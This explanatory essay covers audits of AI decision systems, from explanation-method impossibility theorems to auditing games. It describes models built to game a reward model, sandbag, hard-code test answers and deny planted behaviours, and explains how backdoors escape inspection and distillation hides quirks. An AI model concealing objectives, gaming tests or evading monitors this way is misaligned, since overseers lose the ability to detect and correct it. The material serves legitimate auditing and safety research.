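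A 2026 amendment postponed the rules for these systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The right in Article 86 covers the same systems, so it would naturally start on the new date too, but that date does not expressly apply to Article 86, which leaves some room for dispute. The GDPR right already applies. The European Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR, which *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, by the law firm White & Case, describes as still under negotiation.

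The woman in Vienna had reason to doubt her explanation because she was refused despite a very good score. If a lender invents a plausible reason for a refusal, the applicant has no such clue, and neither the judgment nor Article 86 requires anyone to look for one on the applicant's behalf.

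## Mathematical limits on what explanations can reveal

Suppose our auditor has the model that decides on loans, chooses her own reference data and computes every explanation herself. She may still be unable to answer her question, because models that behave very differently can have identical explanations. This problem exists even when everyone is honest, but a dishonest lender can exploit it by choosing which of those models to build.

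### Two models with the same attribution

Take two models with a single feature x, the size of the loan, on a scale where our applicant has asked for 1:

f(x) = x

g(x) = 3x − 2x²

Two models can have the same attribution but respond differently to a small change in the input. If x is the amount an applicant requests, let f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x². With a baseline of 0, integrated gradients assigns x = 1 an attribution of 1 under both models, since f(1) − f(0) = 1 and g(1) − g(0) = 3 − 2 = 1. But at x = 1 the slope of f is 1 and the slope of g is 3 − 4 = −1. If the score measures risk, asking for slightly less would help the applicant under f and hurt her under g. Because the attributions are identical, she can't use them to determine which model she faces.

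Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that the same thing happens in any moderately rich class of models. Their theorem covers attributions φ with two properties:

Complete: Σⱼ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

Linear: if f(x) = Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ), then φⱼ depends only on fⱼ

where X is a random reference record. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, and many users regard that as a reason to trust them.

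Suppose the auditor wants to know whether the score rises or falls as one feature changes by up to δ, and decides by any rule that looks only at the attribution. Let Spec be the rule's chance of recognising a rising model, and Sens its chance of recognising a falling one, each for the model on which the rule does worst. Then

Spec ≤ 1 − Sens

A coin flip achieves 1/2 for both, so no rule can guarantee a better trade-off than guessing. The same holds for any other pair of behaviours she might want to tell apart, such as the score ignoring postcode or depending on it.

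The theorem assumes that some of the reference data lie outside the range the auditor asks about, and that the model class contains models that behave as described inside that range and extend piecewise linearly outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption.

The proof starts from a model that uses only one feature. The two properties then force that feature's share to equal f(x) − E[f(X)]. For any behaviour near x, one can change the function further away until the average over the reference data produces any chosen share. A model that rises near x and one that falls there can therefore have the same share, much as Geirhos and colleagues found two units with the same feature visualisation.

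This result concerns the worst model in the class, and attributions might be more reliable for ordinary models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied the average case, using models of the form axⁿ − x with a drawn from a normal distribution. They state that at x = 1 the attribution has the wrong sign between 25 and 50 per cent of the time. As printed, the result needs a further condition, probably that the reference data average zero. For n = 2 and reference values split equally between −0.8 and 0.8, the sign is wrong about 31 per cent of the time. If every reference value is 0.8, which the printed conditions also allow, it is wrong only about 2 per cent of the time, so the choice of reference data can matter more than the choice of model.

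Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight data sets, including one on credit approvals. They tested whether explanations could be used to infer if raising a feature raised the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but no method did well on images. The tests involved changes of up to 10 per cent of a feature's range, which favours methods based on small changes around an input. SHAP instead compares a credit applicant, for example, with the whole reference sample, so it partly measures something else, though people often use it to predict the effects of small changes.

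### Advice that has to jump

A refused applicant mostly wants to know what to change. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, call an attribution recourse sensitive if it always points towards a change that would help her enough, whenever she can reach one. If T(x) is the set of records within her reach that would satisfy her, the condition is

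φ(x) = α × (y − x) for some α > 0 and some y in T(x)

It applies wherever T(x) isn't empty, and any y in the set will do.

They prove that for some continuous models, no attribution can both meet this condition and be continuous, meaning that it never jumps between almost identical records. The assumptions are mild. The applicant's satisfaction must depend only on the model's outputs before and after the change, some outputs must satisfy her and others must not, and the possible records must include a straight line longer than the distance she can move.

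Their proof idea uses a model as simple as x². Let x be the difference between the repayment term she asks for and ten years, in suitable units, and suppose that here a higher score is better. She can move x by up to 1 and needs 0.5 more points. Moving up by 1 gains (x + 1)² − x² = 2x + 1 points, which is enough if x is at least −0.25. By symmetry, moving down is enough if x is at most 0.25. The attribution must therefore be negative below −0.25 and positive above 0.25. A continuous attribution would have to pass through zero somewhere between these values, where it would give her no direction even though she could move either way to get the points she needs. SmoothGrad gives 2x for this model, which is continuous but equals zero at x = 0, so it doesn't tell an applicant there which way to move.

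Because counterfactual explanations always give usable advice, their advice must change abruptly between some similar records. Suppose a model refuses every record inside a circle of radius 1. The explanation tells an applicant 0.01 to the right of the centre to move 0.99 to the right, and one 0.01 to the left to move 0.99 to the left. Their records differ by 0.02, but their advice differs by 1.98. The ratio of these differences grows without limit as both records approach the centre, so no certificate that bounds it by a fixed K can cover every record. Somebody who slightly alters a record near the centre can therefore reverse the advice without making it false, and a stability test would wrongly count this against the explanation.

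Fokkema and colleagues would give up continuity first, because the only purpose of the advice is to help. They also suggest listing every direction that works, so that the applicant at x = 0 hears about both. Alternatively, the lender could use a model whose approved records form a convex set, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. The nearest approved record is then always unique and changes continuously as the applicant's record changes. A linear scorecard meets this condition, but they expect problems with most models used in practice.

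Requiring stability causes a different problem when two features carry the same information. One accurate model may rely on income and another, equally accurate, on tax paid. A ranking that is faithful to each model will change when retraining replaces one with the other. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that in such cases no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete, meaning that it puts every pair of features in order. An auditor can avoid the problem by reporting a tie, which is probably the most accurate way to rank income and tax paid.

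### How much one explanation narrows down the model

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask whether an explanation tells the auditor anything about the model that she didn't know from the score alone. She starts with a class F of models that the lender might be using. Let F_predict be those that give the applicant's record x₀ the observed score, and F_explain those that also give it the observed explanation. The explanation is informative if

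Rₙ(F_explain) < Rₙ(F_predict)

where Rₙ is the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a class can fit random labels:

Rₙ(F) = E[ max over f in F of (1/n) × Σᵢ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

The xᵢ are n random inputs and each σᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability.

For example, suppose x is equally likely to lie anywhere from −1 to 1, and F contains the lines wx with w between −1 and 1. The auditor knows that the score at x₀ = 0 is 0, but this rules out no lines because they all pass through the origin. With n = 1, the best line for a random label scores |x₁|, which averages 1/2. The gradient is w, so revealing it leaves only one line. That line fits a random label no better than chance, so the complexity falls from 1/2 to 0 and the explanation is informative.

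Now let F contain every differentiable function with values between −1 and 1. A function can bend inside a tiny region around x₀ to produce the required gradient, then return to its old course before it reaches any of the random inputs. The class fits random labels as well as it did before, so the gradient is uninformative. Similar arguments cover other kinds of explanation:

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
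|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | The gradient's size and rate of change have known limits |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a known limit |
| Anchor (an if-then rule, with the share of covered cases that get the same decision) | A tree of any depth, when the share is below 100% | The depth has a known limit, or the share is 100% |
| Counterfactual | Any continuous function or a tree of any depth | The depth has a known limit, or no closer record would change the decision |

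A lender can also make a gradient informative by guaranteeing a limit on how quickly it changes around the applicant's record, provided the size of the gradient also has a known limit. These guarantees, called certificates, therefore help the auditor learn how the model behaves near that record, as well as hindering anyone who alters inputs.

Günther and colleagues conclude that nobody can deduce anything tangible from today's local explanations unless the developer vouches that the model is simple or the explanation stable. They doubt that such explanations could satisfy Article 86 of the EU's AI Act. This conclusion goes further than their proofs. Under their definition, an ordinary counterfactual is uninformative, but if it changes only the applicant's gender, it proves that the model's decision would have been different for a man. By the same standard, even the decisions on a million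 test applications would be uninformative if the model could be any continuous function, because its outputs between the tested points could be anything. The definition is based on whether the auditor can predict the model's behaviour elsewhere. That standard is reasonable if she wants to judge from one explanation how the lender treats everybody, but too strict if the explanation concerns only one refusal. The positive results are modest too, since an explanation counts as informative if it reduces complexity by any amount.

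*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) proves that an AI that performs well in a complex environment can't have an explanation that is both interpretable and completely faithful. This result doesn't limit approximately faithful explanations, which are the ones people use. *The Query Channel* (2026) shows that LIME and SHAP may fail to find even a simple, valid explanation if the auditor wants more detail than the methods' queries can carry.

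### Backdoors that no efficient inspection finds

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that someone training a model by one standard method can leave a backdoor that no efficient inspection of the weights and training data will detect, provided certain lattice problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. If secure digital signatures exist, a trainer can hide a backdoor in any model from inspectors who can only query it.

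The result applies to interpretability tools because running one is a form of inspection. If a saliency method or a sparse autoencoder reliably gave different results for clean and backdoored models, an inspector could use it as a detector, and the theorem rules out every efficient detector, including those not yet invented. The theorem doesn't rule out an auditor noticing something odd about an input that carries the trigger.

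The proof that a trainer can hide a backdoor from inspectors who hold the weights applies to models trained with random Fourier features, a fairly simple method. A similar result covers networks with a single hidden layer. Neither result establishes that anyone can hide a backdoor this well in a modern language model. But if an auditor finds nothing in a model from an untrusted trainer, that doesn't prove the model is clean.

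### Simpler models and narrower questions

The models f and g become easy to tell apart if the auditor knows that the lender's model can't curve much. Suppose the slope never changes by more than β per unit of x. An attribution of 1 between 0 and 1 means that the average slope is 1, so the slope at x = 1 must be at least

1 − β/2

For g, β is 4 and the lower limit on the slope is −1, which is g's slope. If β is below 2, the slope must be positive, so the applicant can use the attribution to answer their question. Limiting only the slope wouldn't be enough, because Bilodeau and colleagues' proof still works for piecewise linear functions with moderate slopes.

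Simplicity doesn't solve everything, however, since the lender's two-feature model f′ has no curvature at all and its gradient shares still mislead.

Simpler models also make backdoors easier to catch. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a game in which the attacker must make a backdoor work for a randomly chosen trigger while changing at most a share ε of the model's answers. The defender sees the model and one input, and has to say whether that input is the trigger. With unlimited computing time, the defender's best possible confidence is about

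1 − (constant) × VC × ε

or 1/2 if that is higher. VC, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, is the largest number of inputs to which the class can give every possible pattern of yes and no answers. A scorecard that adds up 20 weighted fields has a VC dimension of 21. If a backdoor changes one answer in 100,000, the product VC × ε is 0.00021, and the defender will nearly always win. For a network with millions of weights, the same formula may promise nothing better than a coin flip.

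The defender wins by relearning the model from random examples, predicting its answer to the suspicious input and comparing the prediction with the actual answer. A small sample seldom contains any altered answers, and a majority vote over many samples outweighs the few that give wrong predictions. Christiano and colleagues show that, when computing time is limited, defence remains feasible for every class of models that a computer can learn efficiently. For decision trees, defence takes no longer than running the tree once, provided all inputs are equally likely. Under cryptographic assumptions, defence is infeasible for the class of all programs of reasonable size.

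The lender may object that a simpler model would make worse decisions. In that case the auditor can narrow her question. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient answers one question perfectly, which is whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change in a feature. For larger changes they recommend testing the model directly. To find out whether the output responds to one feature, the auditor changes it at random n times within a range of width δ. If the output can't change faster than L per unit, and ε is the smallest change she cares about, her chance of noticing a real effect is

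1 − (1 − 2ε ÷ (Lδ))ⁿ

The auditor never raises a false alarm. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries give her a 92 per cent chance of detecting the effect. If the effect occurs only at the edge of the range, each query is half as likely to hit it, and she needs 11 queries for a chance above 90 per cent. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that testing ten features that may act together takes roughly 20,000 queries, and effects at the edges could raise that number far higher. As with the search for contradictory explanations, direct testing takes few queries only if the auditor already suspects a particular field.

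### Supervising the training

An undetectable backdoor still has to enter the model at some point, so someone who watches the training may stop a backdoor that an inspector would miss. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest much the same remedy as Yadav and colleagues, a proof that the trainer ran an agreed training program. They add that the proof must also cover the random numbers the program uses. The customer could supply these numbers, or several servers could generate them together, as long as at least one server is honest. Producing such a proof takes considerably more computing than the training itself. The remedy also suits a customer who only rents computing power, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open the harder case in which the trainer also designs the program, as our lender does.

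An attacker can still tamper with the training data when the defender controls the training program and its random numbers. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a backdoor can't have cryptographic protection if it enters only through the labels of the training examples. The training program has to learn the trigger rule from labelled examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same program and recover the rule. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, the attacker can't train it into the model either. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the attacker and the defender succeeded or failed together.

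This gives supervision a clear target, because it only has to close the other routes. But the defender needs examples already identified as triggers, and an auditor who doesn't know whether a backdoor exists won't have any. Kaneko also proves only that the defender can reconstruct the rule, not that the defender can discover that one exists.

A customer who couldn't supervise the training may still be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, show that this depends on the pattern in the true labels, whatever model the attacker supplies. Suppose the true value t(x) is a weighted sum of the fields. Then for any r,

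t(x) = t(x + r) − t(r)

The customer can pick r at random, run the model on x + r and on r, and subtract the second output from the first, without running it on the suspicious input x. If both queries look like ordinary random inputs and the model is wrong on 1 per cent of those, the result is right at least 98 per cent of the time. Loan repayment follows no rule that would make this subtraction work, so a lender could not rely on this method to clean a model it had bought.

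## Audits tested on models with hidden behaviour

Impossibility theorems describe the worst case an auditor could face. To find out how auditors do in practice, researchers train a language model to behave in some undesirable way, keep the behaviour secret, and ask somebody else to find it. They call this an auditing game, and the trained model a model organism. Our auditor suspected postcode from the start, but these auditors know only that something is wrong, so their task is harder.

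Marks, Treutlein and colleagues held the first large auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second model that scores answers in place of human judges and makes mistakes of its own. Marks and colleagues gave their model the hidden objective of getting high scores from its reward model, and trained it to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams discovered the objective. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified it by looking at which features of a sparse autoencoder were active, one of several techniques in the game. The result shows that people can uncover a concealed objective, but a single game with several techniques isn't enough to determine how much the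 autoencoder contributed.

Auditors don't always win these games. In another from 2025, the models were sandbagging, which means doing worse on a test than they could. Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access was not enough to identify them.

### How AuditBench plants and conceals a behaviour

Human teams are hard to assemble, and they can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore gave the auditor's job to a language model, which can start afresh each time. Their benchmark, released in February 2026, has 56 target models, all made from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. Each target plays a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in many conversations, while others appear only in particular circumstances. For example, one target leans towards Russia's interests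 when it discusses policy, and another gives only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic.

The team planted each behaviour in two ways. In transcript distillation, the target trains on 3,000 conversations in which another model displays the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In synthetic document fine-tuning, it trains on 40,000 invented documents about PRISM-4 that describe evaluations in which researchers observed the behaviour. This stage includes no demonstrations, but the target learns the behaviour from the descriptions.

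Many targets then admitted the behaviour when asked. To stop this, the team had one language model interrogate another that was playing a PRISM-4 with the behaviour. The interrogator used direct questions, role play and tricks. In half of its attempts it could also use prefills, writing the first words of the other model's answer, such as an opening that announced a secret goal. Whenever the other model confessed, a third model rewrote the answer to remove the confession.

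Each target learned from these rewritten answers by one of two methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate good examples. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) also uses bad examples, so here it pushed the target towards the rewritten answers and away from the original confessions. Training with either method also included 1,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, so that the target would keep it. Both methods made confessions much rarer, and KTO worked better. Combining the 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of suppressing confessions gives 56 targets.

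The auditing agent was Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target and change the target's standing instructions, and in most tests it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to name ten candidate behaviours, and another model judged whether any of them was right. The agent ran 16 times on each target with each tool.

A success rate of 50 per cent therefore means that, half the time, the agent's list of ten suspected behaviours included the correct one. A human auditor would still have to work out which one it was. Because every target model had a planted behaviour, the rates don't measure how often the agent would report one in a model that had none.

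### Which tools helped

| Tool added to ordinary chat | What it does | Success on all targets |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | The target continues a piece of raw text, outside any conversation | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | The target writes the user's next message instead of its own | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | The target continues an answer that somebody else began | 51.6% |
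| The same three, unscaffolded | The agent writes each prompt itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri | Supplies summaries of 50 earlier test conversations with the target | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Adds a pattern associated with honest answers to the target's internal activity | 22.3% |

"Scaffolded" means a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, runs them all and gives the agent the results. None of the three best tools examines the target model's internals.

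The agent also tried five white-box tools. Two steer the target by adding a pattern to its internal activity. The other three are sparse autoencoders; activation oracles, which describe internal activity in words; and the logit lens, which converts activity from partway through the network into a guess at the next word. How much these tools helped depended on how the team had trained the target.

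| Planted with | Confessions suppressed with | Average success, all tools | White-box tools against chat alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | 51.3% | 6.7 points better |
| Conversations | SFT | – | About the same |
| Documents | KTO | – | 3.5 points worse |
| Conversations | KTO | 22.2% | 3.8 points worse |

On the hardest targets, in the last row, 9 of 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and no tool improved on it by more than 2.1 points. This suggests that no tool helped much, but it is weaker evidence that any did harm. Each tool had 224 runs on these 14 targets, so chance could easily move its success rate by 2 or 3 points. All the tools were also compared with the same 224 chat runs, and a lucky set of those would make every tool look bad.

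The difference between SFT and KTO may also arise partly because Sheshadri and colleagues chose the tools' designs and settings by trying them on 12 of the targets, all trained with SFT. Across the whole benchmark, sparse autoencoders brought little benefit on any type of target. The best example of one helping is a target among those 12 that is sceptical of AI regulation. Chat alone exposed it in 1 of 16 runs, and the autoencoder raised this to 8 by showing features related to AI governance and criticism of government. Activation oracles reached 14, and scaffolded prefilling and text completion each reached 15.

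Some tools produced useful evidence that the agent failed to use. One target model writes code that passes tests by hard-coding the expected results. The autoencoder found features in this model for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles. In two thirds of the runs that offered unscaffolded text completion, the agent never used it. A more capable agent, or an experienced person, might get more from the same tools.

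Other tools misled the agent. Steering targets towards honesty often made them report faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated. With Petri's summaries, the agent recognised in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, that one target gives in to users who are wrong. But it recognised another target's strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, down from 60, because it relied on the summaries and explored less for itself.

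### What the targets had learned to resist

The targets learned to deny their behaviour, even when a prefill began the confession for them. The interrogations used only prompts and prefills, and the training did not reward targets for hiding features from a sparse autoencoder or misleading an activation oracle. Where white-box tools failed on the hardest targets, they therefore failed on models that had not been trained to resist them.

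The comparison with black-box tools needs the same care, because training against confession covered only what a target writes as an assistant. Text completion and user sampling make it write something else. A developer who knew about these two tools could include them in the training, which might shrink the tools' lead. Scaffolded prefilling is a partial exception, because it did nearly as well even though the targets had practised resisting prefills.

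AuditBench measures how well auditors do against a model that denies its hidden behaviour, but it provides very little evidence about how they would do against an adaptive adversary. Other research has shown that developers can train a model to evade detectors that monitor its internal activity.

### Asking questions about internal activity

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's internal activity as input and answers questions about it in ordinary words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained theirs on about a million examples of three kinds. The oracle had to answer questions about instructions the other model had received, answer yes/no questions about a text that model was reading, or guess the words just before or after the point where the activity came from.

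To insert the activity, the software puts placeholder symbols in the oracle's prompt and changes the oracle's own activity at each of them:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v ÷ ‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's activity at the placeholder, v is the activity being examined, and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. If h has length 10 and v has length 50, the software shrinks v to length 10 before adding it. The oracle can therefore read activity from different layers without further adjustment for scale.

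The main test used models with hidden behaviour. Twenty of them give hints about a secret word, such as "gold" or "moon", but never say it. Others answer as if they knew the user's gender, but deny knowing it. Another follows coded instructions without mentioning them. The oracle's training data included no activity from any of these models.

The oracle named the secret word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier white-box method. For the coded instructions, the figures were 59 and 52 per cent. The best black-box method, which let the model finish a user's message that began "The secret is", beat the oracle on one of the three kinds of secret. The oracle matched or beat it on the other two.

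A rate of 21 per cent also means that the oracle was wrong about the word roughly four times in five. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that it often guesses incorrectly and answers even when it has little evidence. An auditor could ask the same question for many prompts and check whether one word recurs, but this would fail if the oracle kept making the same mistake. A sparse autoencoder at least gives her features that she can switch off one at a time, but she can't inspect the oracle's reasoning and has to verify its answers in some other way.

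As in AuditBench, the secret-keeping models had learned not to reveal the secret in their answers but had not been trained to mislead an oracle.

### How the planting affects the result

Szablewski and colleagues tested whether the way a behaviour is trained into a model affects how easily tools find it. They trained 61 small models, with about a billion weights each, to have one of three harmless quirks: treating false facts about baking cakes as true, favouring Italian food, or mentioning submarines whenever the subject was military. The team used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Differences in how easily a tool found that quirk were therefore unlikely to come from how often the models showed it.

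The differences were large, and no training method consistently made the quirk easiest to detect. One method added the quirk during a normal stage of the model's original training instead of in a separate round afterwards. This is closer to how a real fault might arise, and the resulting models were usually among the hardest to interpret.

Distillation, in which a clean "student" model is trained on the answers of a "teacher" model that already has the quirk, hid quirks even better. Activation oracles identified the quirk in 16.3 per cent of tests on students, compared with 41.1 per cent for models trained directly. The rate dropped to 5.6 per cent when the teacher had learned its quirk by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual training data have an unnatural style that leaves traces in the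 model, and that a student is never trained on those data.

The team wasn't trying to hide anything, but a developer who was could choose a training method that leaves few traces, such as distillation, without knowing which tool the auditor would use. Distillation also takes little compute. The strongest results in the study required the auditor to compare the suspect model with a clean original, which a dishonest developer would be unlikely to supply. Sparse autoencoders gave so little usable signal that the team left them out of its main results.

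Planting a behaviour can also damage a model in ways that distort the test. In AuditBench, a fault in the KTO training data made one target model add an invented user reply to the end of 66 per cent of its responses to a set of test prompts. An auditor might have mistaken this for the hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments.

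Less obvious damage may have affected other studies. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 19 of the models that Szablewski and colleagues had built. The logit lens recovered quirks better from models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. Very narrow training can leave traces that make a planted quirk too easy to find, but a damaged model can also make the logit lens look worse than it would on an undamaged one. The correlation doesn't prove that the damage was the cause, since the training method could have affected both.

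The same team reexamined 80 models from *Pando* (2026), a benchmark closer to our lender's case. Its 720 models were each trained to make a decision, such as whether to buy a car, by following a hidden decision tree over ten labelled fields. Some explain their decisions truthfully, some falsely and some not at all. When the explanations were truthful, ordinary prompting did at least as well as every white-box method. This result doesn't help our auditor much, because the lender's explanations may be false.

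### Scoring explanations by prediction

Auditing games need planted behaviours so that an auditor's answer can be checked against a known one. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) tests explanations of behaviour that nobody planted, by checking whether they help to predict what the model would do if the input were different.

One example is a coding mistake by Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. A user's program contained a function called randomNum, with parameters named max and min. Gemma wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, but it returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers. When an investigating program renamed the parameters a and b, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30. We would expect this drop if the parameter names caused the mistake, but not if poor arithmetic did.

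The team automated the process with a program that runs a model 30 times on each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and picks out unexpected behaviour. The program then runs 5 to 15 experiments that each change the prompt and measure how often the behaviour still occurs. The team used the results to write claims such as "renaming the parameters would change how often this happens by at least 30 percentage points". They labelled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out the doubtful cases in between.

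A second language model then estimated the probability that each claim was true, without running the experiment. It always saw the conversation, and in some tests it could also use one of three tools that read the target's activity: activation oracles, sparse autoencoders or natural language autoencoders. Anthropic introduced the last of these in May 2026. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June* describes how one part of a natural language autoencoder turns a piece of internal activity into a written description, and another tries to rebuild the activity from that description alone.

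The table shows how well three predictors did on 1,294 claims about Gemma. The score is the chance that a predictor gives a random true claim a higher probability than a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
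| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. Neither more tool calls nor an overnight search for better prompts and settings changed the result.

The tools did influence the answers, sometimes for better and sometimes for worse. In one conversation, Gemma had to look up the goals of a streamer on Twitch, a video site, but the user hadn't said which streamer. Gemma filled in "xqc", copied from the default setting of an unrelated function. The natural language autoencoder described Gemma as thinking of famous streamers. Because xqc is a famous streamer, the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would not change what Gemma filled in. Without the tool, the predictor had leaned towards the right answer because it had noticed where else "xqc" appeared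 in the prompt.

Descriptions like this usually mentioned both the changed feature and the behaviour, but only 0.6 per cent of the true claims came with a description that explicitly named the feature as the cause. Similarly, if a tool told our auditor that the lender's model had represented "foreign-sounding name" and "refuse" while processing a letter, she still wouldn't know whether the name had led to the refusal.

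Karvonen and colleagues use this result to warn against relying on planted behaviours. A quirk from narrow training tends to appear in the internal activity as something out of place, such as a secret word that occurs nowhere in the conversation, and an auditor can find it by looking for such anomalies. The cause of a natural behaviour is often an ordinary part of the prompt, so the auditor has to work out which of many ordinary parts mattered. Success in auditing games may therefore be a poor guide to success with real faults.

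The warning about how the tools work is convincing, but the paper overstates the contrast with earlier results. It cites AuditBench as a study in which tools of this kind clearly helped, but white-box tools there helped on only one of the four types of target. By design, the predictor in the new test could read the model's activity but not alter it, because altering it would come close to running the experiment. Tools that trace the computation from one part of the network to the next might also do better, but the team didn't test any.

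Anyone who can query a model can run these experiments without a prediction. The auditor could change the name in an applicant's letter, run the lender's model 30 times on each version and compare the refusals. An investigation like those described here costs about $2. Because both versions read like ordinary letters, they would be harder for a model to distinguish from real applications than LIME's artificial records. This method would miss rare behaviour, and this study also considered only behaviour that occurred in at least 30 per cent of answers.

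Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers. The models improved greatly, to about the level of Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same conversations. But a model trained on data about its own behaviour predicted that behaviour no better than a second model trained on the same data. The improvement therefore came from the data, with no sign that the model had special insight into itself. Training models to give free-form explanations of their behaviour was less successful. On new cases, these explanations helped weak readers make predictions but misled strong readers, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

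### Interpretability in audits of released models

Developers already use these tools to examine models before release. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6. They pointed to cases where the model seemed to treat a conversation as a test without saying so, and the company checked these findings with independent methods. In April 2026, it examined Claude Mythos Preview using sparse autoencoder features, patterns that correspond to emotions, and written descriptions of internal activity.

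Anthropic combined this work with other evidence about Mythos Preview. The system card, which reports Anthropic's tests of the model, also covers its capabilities, its cybersecurity skills and a broad assessment of its behaviour. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) draws on how people use the model, experience with earlier models, and checks on the training data and environments. The company also considered how well the model can keep secrets and how far it can reason without showing its reasoning.

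In these audits, interpretability matters most where other methods have the least to offer. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5 apply it to questions with no known right answer, such as whether a model suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. Most of the examples come with caveats about how far to trust the tool. The caveats are justified, since the same kinds of tool failed to improve predictions when the researchers could check the answer.

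These are also cases of a developer auditing its own model. If the developer is honest, the main worry is that training introduced a fault that the model's answers conceal. An outsider would also worry that the developer might report only the reassuring findings, and would need some of the deeper access discussed earlier to rule that out.

Tests of secret-keeping can help with the first worry. If a model fails to keep a secret even when instructed to, it is less likely to be hiding an objective from every tool, so a clean result from a sparse autoencoder becomes more believable. But this evidence depends on the model trying to keep the secret, and a sandbagging model would fail on purpose.
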